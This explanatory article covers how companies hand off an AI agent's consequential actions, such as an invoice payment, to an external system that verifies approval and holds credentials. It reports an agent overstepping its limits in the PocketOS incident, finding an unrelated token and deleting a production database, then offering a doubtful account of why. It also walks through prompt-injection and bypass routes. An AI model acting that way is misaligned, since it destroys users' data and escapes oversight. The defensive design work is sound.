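# Handing off an AI agent's high-risk actions to an external system, and what that system must verify

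## Agents, side effects and the idea of a handoff

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it choose and call tools, such as a payment service, a database or an email account. Companies use agents for work that ends in a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message.

A handoff is a way to control the side effects that matter most. The agent may only request a consequential action. The external system, a separate service that the agent does not control, runs its own checks on the request and performs the action if they pass. It holds the credentials (the passwords and keys that the action requires), so the agent cannot perform the action alone. Often a person must also approve the action, and most of the difficulty lies in how the external system can establish that this person approved it.

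In the invented example used throughout, a company asks its accounts agent to pay the supplier Nordholm EUR 1,840 for invoice 2093. The company's rules require a manager to approve the payment before it goes out.

### From text to a side effect

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a specification of its inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then outputs another request or stops. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that the Claude models never run anything themselves and that the developer's code runs the tools, except for a few, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers.

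For invoice 2093, the model might output a request to a payment tool with a payee, an account number, an amount and the invoice number. The request is only text until a program with access to the company's bank account acts on it. In the simplest set-up, that program runs every well-formed request, even if the supplier does not exist or the agent is not allowed to pay that amount. A correct format answers only the first of four questions that *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, separates: whether the software can interpret the fields, whether the named objects exist, whether this actor may ask for this effect, and whether a person accepted exactly this effect.

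Some code has to run between an agent's request for an action and its execution. The designer can choose whose code that is, and in a handoff it belongs to an external system.

### Why some effects are hard to undo

Some mistakes cannot be reversed, but for many actions a company can sensibly let its agents act freely and repair any damage afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint on tools for agents, sets out when this works. The earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is undoing the action can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

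The high-risk actions fail one or more of these conditions. After a company makes a payment, it can recover the money only if the recipient or a bank returns it. A published page can be taken down, but people may already have read it. Deletion can be undone only if a complete copy exists. After a deployment, the release of new software to the machines that customers use, engineers can usually reinstall the old version, but that does not undo the orders and emails the faulty version has already sent.

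Waghmare and Sufi turn this into a scale of five classes, with a suggested policy for each.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has observed | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
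| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously |

The classification of actions is less settled than it looks in the table. The labels that Waghmare and Sufi gave to 536 existing tools are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft label and 67 were higher. Other 2026 preprints classify actions differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as an error that a cancellation message can offset, and reserves "irreversible" for cases such as deleted account archives and completed financial settlements. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies every sent email as irreversible, because the software that sent it cannot restore the earlier state on its own. The stricter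 classification seems better for deciding which actions to hand off, since a correction only helps if the recipient reads it before acting on the mistake.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, someone else edited the file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight cases. Reversible effects can also be serious. If a supplier refunds a wrong payment a month later, the company may still have been short of cash for that month. UT Austin's slides sort effects by both consequence and reversibility, and place emails and deployments among the effects that need a human to approve the exact action.

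### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Besides making mistakes of its own, an agent can be manipulated through material that outsiders wrote. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a sentence in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him. An invoice carries the same risk, because someone outside the company wrote it and the accounts agent must read it to do its job.

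Older software had a related weakness, in which an attacker's input to a website ran as a command on the database. Developers can prevent this because a database engine handles commands and stored data differently, and they can enforce that separation. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

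He also suggests a better comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program misled into using its legitimate power for someone who lacks that power. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the term. Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and its customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics, so the operators let it write files in its home directory, which also held the billing file. Customers could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer wasn't allowed to write there, but the compiler was, so the company lost its billing data.

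Hardy found no faulty line in the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the operators added the license. Forbidding the billing file by name would have protected only that file. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he would have had none for the billing file.

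An accounts agent with the company's bank credentials is in the compiler's position, or arguably a worse one. Its authority comes from the company, but its instructions may come from any text it reads. Stack Overflow's June 2026 article *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* points out that a direct request to a program carries the caller's identity, but a sentence does not. Unless other code reattaches that identity before the tool runs, the requester's permissions don't limit what the tool does. Quarkslab, a security company, demonstrated this on a small medical assistant it had built for the purpose. A stricter prompt blocked a direct request for another patient's records but not an injected one. A check inside the tool that compared the requested patient with the logged-in user blocked the injected request. This is a single demonstration with an older model, but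 the check does not depend on which model is used.

### The reference monitor

Computer security had an answer to untrustworthy programs long before there were agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some legitimate user might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. He attached three requirements to the mechanism that does the checking:

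- It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch the protection off.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson used GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, to show how systems failed. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, and it was far too large to verify, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. The US standards body NIST still lists the requirements as a control in its security catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that control.

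Anderson assumed that every user is positively identified at all times and left the means of identification outside the model. This limit matters for approvals because a reference monitor can enforce a rule that only a manager may release a payment, but cannot by itself establish that the person who released it was the manager.

### Where to put the check

With those requirements in hand, it is easier to see why a handoff differs from two cheaper arrangements with the same aim.

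The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "ask the manager before you pay." In *Ring-0 by Default*, a preprint that compares coding agents with operating systems, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that rules in the prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model may fail to apply the rule, other text may override it, and no one can test a large model's behavior exhaustively. Such an instruction probably reduces mistakes, and there is little reason to leave it out. But if the only evidence of the manager's consent is a sentence that the model itself can write, the instruction does not restrict what the agent can do.

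A second arrangement puts an approval step in the agent's own process. Many agents run on a framework, a ready-made library that handles the loop of requests and results, and several frameworks can pause for a human decision. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks with small fixed programs and no model. Five had an approval step that came before the action. In all five, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not occur on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a company would meet the problem. They do show that a pause inside the framework is not a dependable barrier. The paper is a preprint, and Khan proposes his own gate as the fix. Li and colleagues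 found a similar weakness in three widely used coding agents, where the access checks were in individual tools and a file change that one tool blocked went through using another.

A handoff moves both the check and the power to act out of the agent's process. The power to act moves too because a compromised agent with valid credentials can use them to do harm, according to *KedgeFlow* (2026), a preprint on agents that manage computing infrastructure. In KedgeFlow's design, a separate component checks each proposed action and, if it passes, issues a signed permission for that action, target and parameters.

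A handoff works as a reference monitor only if the check is "always invoked". This condition, called complete mediation, means that every route to the protected effect passes through the check. If the accounts agent can also reach the bank through a forgotten script with a stored password, it can bypass the external system. One way to close such routes is to place the monitor on the host machine's input and output channels. *Kairos* (2026), another preprint, does this on the ground that a monitor at the tool layer detects only the actions an agent declares. Khan's repair also depends on complete mediation, which he says whoever installs the gate must ensure.

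### Digests and signatures

Two standard tools from cryptography recur in the designs that follow. The first is a digest, a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always give the same digest, and in practice any change, even to one digit of an amount, gives a different one. If the external system keeps the digest of the payment that the manager approved and computes a new one from the payment it is about to make, a mismatch means the payment changed after approval.

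A digest doesn't identify who produced it, since anyone can compute one, including the agent. A digital signature adds this link to a signer. The signer computes it from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those data. The signature doesn't show what the signer saw or understood. If the agent can use the manager's key, a valid signature is no evidence that the manager did anything.

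### Three questions about invoice 2093

Suppose the accounts agent asks the external system to pay Nordholm and adds that the manager has approved. An agent's own statement that someone approved is an approval claim. The claim may be true, but it may also rest on a misread email or on a line that a stranger wrote into the invoice. So the external system has to establish who approved the payment from evidence that the agent could not have produced.

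It also has to establish exactly what the manager approved. A reply of "yes, pay Nordholm" doesn't specify an amount or a bank account, and she may have meant last month's invoice. Even if she approves EUR 1,840 for invoice 2093, she has not approved an account number, which is the detail a fraudster would most want to change.

Finally, the external system must check that the approval still holds. If the manager approves the payment on Monday and it goes out on Thursday, a colleague might pay the invoice by hand in between, Nordholm might cancel it, or the manager might change her mind. Her signature from Monday would still be valid in each case.

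## How a handoff works, from request to result

A handoff divides the payment of invoice 2093 into stages, and the agent controls only the first. The table shows these stages for a handoff that combines features of several published designs. If the company's rules allow an action outright, the handoff skips the approval stage.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the agent can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
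| Propose | The task and the invoice | A request to pay Nordholm EUR 1,840 into a given account | Every field of the request |
| Validate and hold | The request, and the agent's identity from a source it does not control | A stored copy of the request, or a rejection | Nothing in the stored copy |
| Apply policy | The stored copy, the company's rules and current facts | Allow, deny or ask | Neither the rules nor the choice of which rules apply |
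| Approve | The stored copy, shown to the manager | Approval, refusal or expiry | Not the channel to the manager |
| Execute | The stored copy and the bank credentials | The payment and the bank's reply | Neither the credentials nor the connection to the bank |
| Report back | The bank's reply | A result, such as "paid" | Only this result |

### From proposal to held request

The agent writes every field of the request, so the external system has to treat all of it as unverified, including any claim that the manager has already approved the action. The agent's identity should come from outside the request. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway based on one that their employer, the software company Redpanda Data, runs in production. There, the platform that runs the agent attaches the identity to each call.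 If the agent supplied its own identity, it could claim to be a different agent with looser rules.

The gateway then translates the request into terms that rules can use, such as who is acting, which operation it is and which object it affects. Software called a connector does this for each service, and the rules cannot cover anything the connector leaves out. For example, if the bank accepts a future payment date but the connector ignores that field, a rule about payment dates has no effect. Millstone and colleagues therefore want the gateway to deny calls with such gaps unless the company controls them in some other way.

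Once the request is complete, the external system stores a copy and waits. *Kairos* gives a good reason for this pause. A monitor that can only release or refuse an action must decide as soon as it appears, when the monitor often cannot tell whose instruction led to it. It will therefore block legitimate work or let attacks through. Holding the action gives the monitor time to collect more evidence, including a person's decision.

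### Policy, approval and execution

In the gateway that Millstone and colleagues describe, every call is denied by default. Rules from the owner of the data or account can make a call eligible, and rules for the particular agent can only make the result stricter. The gateway then permits, denies or defers the call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has the same three outcomes and lists what the decision should depend on: who delegated the task, whether the instruction came from that person or from content the agent retrieved, and the class and value of the action. The origin of the instruction is probably the hardest of these to supply because a monitor can only approximate it, whereas the amount and payee are already in the request.

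For invoice 2093, the outcome is to ask the manager. The request waits on a channel that the agent cannot read or forge, and only an authorized approver can resolve it. Her approval releases the stored request but does not let her rewrite it or override a denial by the account's owner. If she never answers, the request expires and counts as denied. UT Austin's slides include the same rule, that an operator's unavailability never counts as permission. A company can send an unanswered request to a second manager before it expires.

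After approval, the external system executes its stored copy of the request and accepts no new version from the agent. If the agent instead sent the payment itself after approval, its request could differ from the one the manager saw. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint, prevents this by making a gate the only component that can turn a proposed action into an executable call.

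The agent also needs to know whether its action went through, but it doesn't need to know why. According to *Kairos*, the monitor must tell the agent about a refusal, or the agent may continue as if the action had taken place. The accounts agent might, for example, email Nordholm that the money is on its way. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a denied call returns a plain failure and a deferred one returns "pending," with no rules named, and the gateway filters the service's replies before the agent reads them. The reasons can go to the people running the system. UT Austin's slides suggest that a blocked action should produce a short packet with the reason, the state the system observed and a proposed next action.

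### Why the credentials sit outside the agent

If the accounts agent had the bank password, it could skip every stage after the first. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "authorization by exposure" for the common practice of giving an agent a reusable secret so that it can act. One successful prompt injection can then copy the secret out, and whoever receives it can use it even after the agent has stopped. The paper cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) that found exploitable and persistent credential leaks in 520. Limited access tokens reduce the damage but do not remove the problem, because the agent can still reuse them within their limits.

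Storing credentials outside the agent doesn't have to change how the agent works. In Yu and colleagues' design, the agent makes its usual call with a reference in place of the password, and the external system substitutes the real credential when it executes the call. A leaked reference does no harm because it names the credential without giving any power to use it.

GitHub follows a similar principle in Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents on the software projects it hosts. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in an isolated container, and a separate gateway container holds the credentials for its tools. Even the key to the agent's own language model is kept outside its container, in a proxy. GitHub concedes that this isolation makes the agent less useful, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and files. As a compromise, GitHub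 gives the agent read-only access to the host machine's files and hides selected locations.

### SUDP: a secret used for one operation

A password vault can keep a secret away from the agent and still open it for a request that nobody approved. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), which Yu and colleagues propose, ties the opening of the secret to the approval. The external system's role in the protocol is that of a custodian, which uses the secret for one authorized operation and never gives it to the agent. For invoice 2093 it would work like this:

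1. During setup, the custodian encrypts the bank credential. Opening it requires a key that the manager's device can regenerate with her passkey, a sign-in credential held in a phone or security key. The custodian keeps no readable copy of that key.
2. The agent requests the payment. The custodian prepares a complete description of the operation, including when the approval expires and how many executions it covers, and adds a random value that works only once.
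3. The manager's device shows her the operation. If she approves, a single use of her passkey signs the operation together with the random value and regenerates the key. Her device sends both to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
4. The custodian uses up the random value, checks the expiry and the signature, opens the credential and makes the payment.
5. The agent receives the result of the payment and nothing that it could use to make another.

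The custodian stores the secrets encrypted under a key K, and it stores K encrypted under a second key, W, which comes from the manager's passkey. A thief who copies the custodian's disk gets both encrypted values but neither key, so he cannot recover the bank credential. By contrast, the software that runs an ordinary vault can usually open it at any time.

Yu and colleagues, who designed SUDP, used public documentation to compare it with ten other approaches. In their ratings, secret managers and credential proxies keep the secret from the agent to varying degrees but do not tie a person's approval to a specific operation. Protocols for delegating authority to agents do more to record who authorized what, but leave the agent with authority it can reuse. Although the designers were rating their own system against others, the two gaps they identify seem real.

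SUDP adds little computing time. In a test on one machine, a complete call took 1.21 milliseconds, against 0.45 for a direct call with an ordinary token. The test simulated the passkey in software and had no human approver, so it doesn't measure how long the accounts agent would wait for a manager. The security proofs were done by hand, and Yu and colleagues leave machine-checked analysis to later work. The proofs apply only if the description includes every field that matters, the manager's device displays it faithfully, and the custodian's call follows from it alone. An attacker who controls the custodian while the secret is in use can still read it.

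### Closing the other routes

According to the preprint *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a handoff helps only with complete mediation, meaning that every access is checked, and this requires isolating the agent. The preprint traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work. In its example, a tool reads a mailbox while the agent deletes messages from it through some other access, so a check on the tool cannot guarantee what the tool will find.

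Hiding a tool from the agent's list does not prevent calls to it. Millstone and colleagues point out that a tool that still runs when called needs a check where it runs. Li and colleagues add that a second model used as a monitor still reads text the agent controls.

A designer can easily overestimate how many paths the check covers. *Governed MCP* deals with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and builds the check into an operating system. Its first version claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through the check. The revised version (2026) withdraws that claim, after a new test harness listed 59 reachable paths and found that 43 of them passed through the check. The check covered every tool call, but six paths lower in the operating system were still unchecked.

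For the accounts agent, the company would likewise list every credential that can move its money and every machine from which the bank accepts instructions. It would then revoke the password in the forgotten script and ask the bank to accept payment instructions only from the external system. It would have to repeat these steps whenever someone gives the agent a new tool.

### Forms of deployment

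A gateway in front of many services gives the company one set of rules and one place for credentials, whether the agent is sending an email, changing a database or paying an invoice. Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of their gateway in 3,621 trials with four models and mock versions of two business systems. In the main comparison, the gateway reduced the share of trials with a violation from 57.6% to 0.2%. A violation meant that protected data reached the agent or its answer, or that a forbidden change went through. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, although more of their runs did useful work without a violation. The trials did not cover long-lived human approvals or the production system's write controls, so they are better evidence about leaked data than about payments. A gateway can fail if a connector misinterprets a service or if the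 agent can reach a service without going through the gateway.

The service that performs the action can also check it. If the bank itself requires the manager's approval, a forgotten script can't bypass the check, because every payment goes through the bank. The bank also knows the current balance and whether it has already processed the same invoice. But it knows less about the agent's assignment, so two requests may look equally valid to it when only one is part of the job. The company also depends on each provider to build a suitable check. A gateway can be combined with such a service. In *KAIJU* (2026), another preprint, a gate sends the tool's name, its parameters and the caller's identity to an outside service, which allows or denies the call.

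A draft-then-commit pair splits one tool into two. The first prepares the payment, with payee, account and amount, and changes nothing at the bank. The second carries out a prepared payment. UT Austin's slides contrast this with giving an agent production credentials and a goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone," where the agent discovers the targets and recipients only as it acts. A draft gives the manager an exact payment to approve, and discarding a bad draft does no harm. The pair is simple to add to an existing service, but it gives no protection if the agent can call the second tool freely, so that tool must require evidence of approval from a source other than the agent.

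Some approvals take days, and a program that waits in memory may crash or restart in the meantime. A durable workflow saves its progress and resumes when a decision arrives. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from a company that hosts such workflows, describes an approval step that can wait for months. Its expense example times out after seven days, and a companion example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. Waiting this long increases the chance that the invoice changes or that someone pays it by hand. A durable workflow also doesn't, by itself, establish who made the decision. In Cloudflare's sample code, the approval function records any approver name the caller passes, and the sample screen always passes "admin." A real deployment would have to take the name from an authenticated login.

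The remaining form gives the agent no write access at all and applies its proposed changes in a separate job. GitHub Agentic Workflows calls these changes "safe outputs." While the agent runs, it can read a project and add requests to a file, such as one to open an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks). When it finishes, a job with write permission picks up the file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets out seven steps for that job in a fixed order:

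1. Check that each request has the right structure.
2. Count the requests of each type against a limit.
3. Clean the text of harmful content.
4. Remove links to sites outside an approved list, if there is one.
5. Check that any other project the request targets is on the list of allowed ones.
6. Resolve references to items that the same batch will create.
7. Make the change.

A request that fails any of the first six steps never reaches the seventh. Most failures stop only that request, but exceeding a limit rejects the whole batch. Unless the workflow's author decides otherwise, the agent cannot choose which existing issue or comment thread it writes to, because the event that started the workflow determines it.

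Under this arrangement, even a fully compromised agent has no write access, and the job can examine the whole batch before anything changes. The drawback is that results come late. SSW's *chain agentic workflows together* warns that a later step cannot use the result of a write in the same run, so developers have to split dependent steps into separate workflows. Safe outputs also do not require a person's approval by default. GitHub's draft offers a preview mode for human review, but acknowledges that an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. A company could handle invoices the same way, with the agent preparing a day's payments and a separate job paying those that the manager approves.

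### Which actions run, which are reported and which wait

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility, because a manager who had to approve every database lookup would soon stop reading the requests. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk actions run and notify the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person to approve them. AWS advises companies to write these tiers as rules that the gateway enforces, since a classification that exists only in a reference document can't block an action.

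The invoice task includes actions from several tiers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating further agents. Reading the invoice has no side effects, writing a draft for a person is fully reversible, and releasing a payment is irreversible. Only the payment needs the manager, so the agent can do most of its work without her.

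Besides reversibility, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades whether an action affects anyone other than the user and whether it gives another party lasting access. It reserves its highest grade for sequences in which each completed action is more severe than the one before. A system that grades every call separately would miss this escalation. *KAIJU* also lets the same tool carry a different impact depending on its parameters. For example, a payment tool might deserve a lower tier for a transfer between the company's own accounts than for a transfer to a new supplier.

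What the agent has done earlier also matters. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once the agent has read data, assigns the strictest class to any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of one older model. In all 29 runs where they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, the rule would have required approval before that action. A simpler rule based on reading and writing would have required it in 18. The improvement depended entirely on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the stricter rule produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler one. Even so, about three requests for every two runs is a considerable burden if people are to read them all.

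The external system has to assign the tier because the tier determines whether the payment needs the manager's approval. If the agent could assign it, an instruction injected into an invoice could cause the agent to label the payment "routine," and the approval stage would never begin. *KAIJU* has the tool's author, rather than the model, declare the impact, and it limits what a task may do based on what triggered it.

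A tool's own description is only a slightly safer basis. MCP lets tools carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive," but under its specification, developers should trust these hints only if they trust the source. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their classes, the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. The hints would have allowed actions by 20 tools that the draft labels sent for approval, and required approval for 41 that the labels allowed. The labels are not final, so these differences do not necessarily mean the hints are wrong.

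Waghmare and Sufi assign unclassified tools to the strictest class and lower it only for a narrow form of call that someone has identified as safe. Even a database command that begins with the word for reading isn't necessarily safe, because it can invoke functions that change data. The agent can ask only for a stricter class. If it notices something odd about Nordholm's account number, it can safely make that request, since the worst result is an unnecessary question to the manager.

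## What a handoff protects against, and what it leaves exposed

A handoff can stop a harmful payment without anyone knowing why the agent requested it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, makes this point about two attacks. In one, an outsider plants an instruction in an invoice. In the other, someone corrupts the model before the company installs it. Both attacks result in a request to a tool, and a check on that request works the same way for both. This is useful because detecting a deliberately corrupted model is still an open research problem. But the check only works under certain conditions, which depend on where the harm comes from.

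### Five sources of harm

The most common source of a bad request is an honest mistake. Suppose the accounts agent misreads EUR 1,840 as EUR 18,400. The external system can catch the error if it compares the request with the company's purchase order, or if the manager notices the amount. If its only rule is a limit of EUR 20,000, the payment goes through. The system therefore needs facts that did not come from the agent, and it will still miss a mistake if those facts contain the same one.

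In prompt injection, an outsider's text changes the agent's request. A hidden line in the invoice might replace Nordholm's account number with another. The external system stops the payment if it has its own list of verified accounts that the agent cannot add to. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. A company that once let an agent compile its supplier list from old invoices would violate this requirement, and a fraudster's account might already be on the list.

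A model can also exceed its authorized scope without outside influence, by taking a step nobody asked for because it seems to help with the task. A list of forbidden actions would have to anticipate that step, so denying by default, as Millstone and colleagues' gateway does, is safer. Complete mediation is especially important here because an agent trying to finish its task may look for another route when the first one fails.

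An attacker who takes over the agent's process (the running software around the model) can send any request and attach any claim of approval. The handoff limits the attacker to what the rules allow that agent to do, as long as the external system and its channel to the approver are outside that process. The attacker can still read everything the agent can read.

The agent can't leak credentials that stay in the external system. But an old script or configuration file may contain a copy that the bank still accepts, and the handoff doesn't prevent that copy from being leaked or used.

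| Source of harm | What the handoff can stop | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A request that conflicts with the company's rules or records | The external system has facts that did not come from the agent |
| Prompt injection | A request that the injected text has pushed outside the rules | No model output can change the rules or the lists they use |
| Model exceeding its authorized scope | Any action that the rules do not explicitly allow | The agent can find no other route to the effect |
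| Compromised agent process | Anything beyond what the rules allow that agent | The external system and its evidence of approval are outside the process |
| Leaked credentials | Theft of the credentials from the agent | No working copy remains within the agent's reach |

### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

Most agent software already has some access control, but a handoff can add checks that it lacks. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, examined the public source code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, which he calls capability gating. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. For example, a developer can give a support agent a refund tool, but the toolkit won't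 check whether this agent may refund this amount to this customer. The audit did not cover any checks Stripe's servers may run afterwards.

To show the difference, Mellafe Zuvic fixed a model's output in advance as a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's standard code carried out the request on a mock payment system. He then put his own gate, ScopeGate, in front of the tool. It denies any tool that its policy does not list, any argument outside a list of permitted values, and any amount above a ceiling. It also denies certain actions if they lack an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate stopped the redirected payout because the attacker's account was not on the verified list.

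ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. In a longer run, a second model received the reason for each denial and adjusted its next attempt. Over 40 rounds it produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied every one. In a separate test, all ten legitimate calls passed.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper is a preprint, and Mellafe Zuvic wrote the gate, the policy and the prepared attacks himself. Ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often the gate would block normal work. A gate that wrongly denied one call in five would still allow all ten about one time in nine. He also ran ScopeGate inside the agent's application and assumed that attackers control text but not code, so the results do not cover a compromised agent process. The demonstration does show that a check on the account number stops an attack that a restricted list of tools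 lets through.

Some models would make such a request far more often than others. In a companion test with 27 models, the twelve cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models in 19%. One flagship never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models did so every time. Choosing a better model should reduce bad requests, but a company can't count on it to eliminate them.

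### PocketOS: one token and one call

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the production database that the company's customers were using on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted about 30 hours after the deletion.

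The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then made one call to Railway, which Crane says took nine seconds, and deleted the volume containing the production data along with the backups stored with it.

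The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands from its instructions. This explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. The quoted rule was also about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, not about storage. Crane is still right that enforcement belongs in the provider's tokens and in the code that handles destructive requests, rather than in a prompt.

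#### Which check would have stopped it

Verifying the token would not have stopped the request, because the token was genuine. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, employee Abdelwahab writes that the company's API carried out the request as it would have for any script.

Crane proposes requiring the caller to type the volume's name before deleting it. This protects people from slips, but an agent can type the name just as easily. At best, typing it might have led the agent to notice that the volume was not part of staging. Crane also proposes approval through a separate channel, such as a text message. That would have stopped the deletion if the message identified the volume as production data and the agent could not answer it.

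A narrower token could also have stopped the deletion, depending on what it restricted. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, down to a single project and environment, but that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. These accounts conflict, but the restrictions Abdelwahab lists mostly concern where a token works, not which operations it permits. A token restricted to staging would have blocked the call. If the domains belonged to production, however, a token for managing them would have needed production access, and could presumably have deleted the volume too. A token restricted to domain operations would have prevented the deletion whichever environment the domains belonged to.

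Railway already had a delay that might have saved the data. Volumes deleted from its dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups. The delay would not have prevented the agent's call, and PocketOS might still have gone offline, but Crane could have reversed the deletion himself.

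The delay still covers only some ways of destroying data. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway customer docrocket-mad describes losing an active business's records to a command run inside the database. The volume survived, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped. The accepted reply calls this a very different scenario from PocketOS.

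A handoff on PocketOS's side would not have helped by itself either. As long as the token was in a readable file and Railway accepted it, the agent could have bypassed any gateway PocketOS installed.

#### How much data PocketOS lost

The accounts also conflict on the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The data loss matches what Crane described before the recovery. The outage length is doubtful, since Crane wrote in his post that his customers were by then operating again on the old backup.

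Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. He adds that the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane confirms the recovery. The loss was therefore most likely temporary. Crane does not say in the post whether the recovery was complete, so that claim comes from Railway, which has an obvious interest in making it.

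### Instagram: a check that did not work

The PocketOS agent found a way around its limits. At Meta, the AI tool did what its developers intended, but a check assigned to other software failed.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted support tool that emailed password-reset links on request to people locked out of their Instagram accounts. The system was supposed to check that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. A bug in a separate piece of code prevented it from doing this properly, so it sent links for other people's accounts to addresses that strangers supplied. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it on 31 May. In the letter, Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound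 because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners, and the same probably applies to the total.

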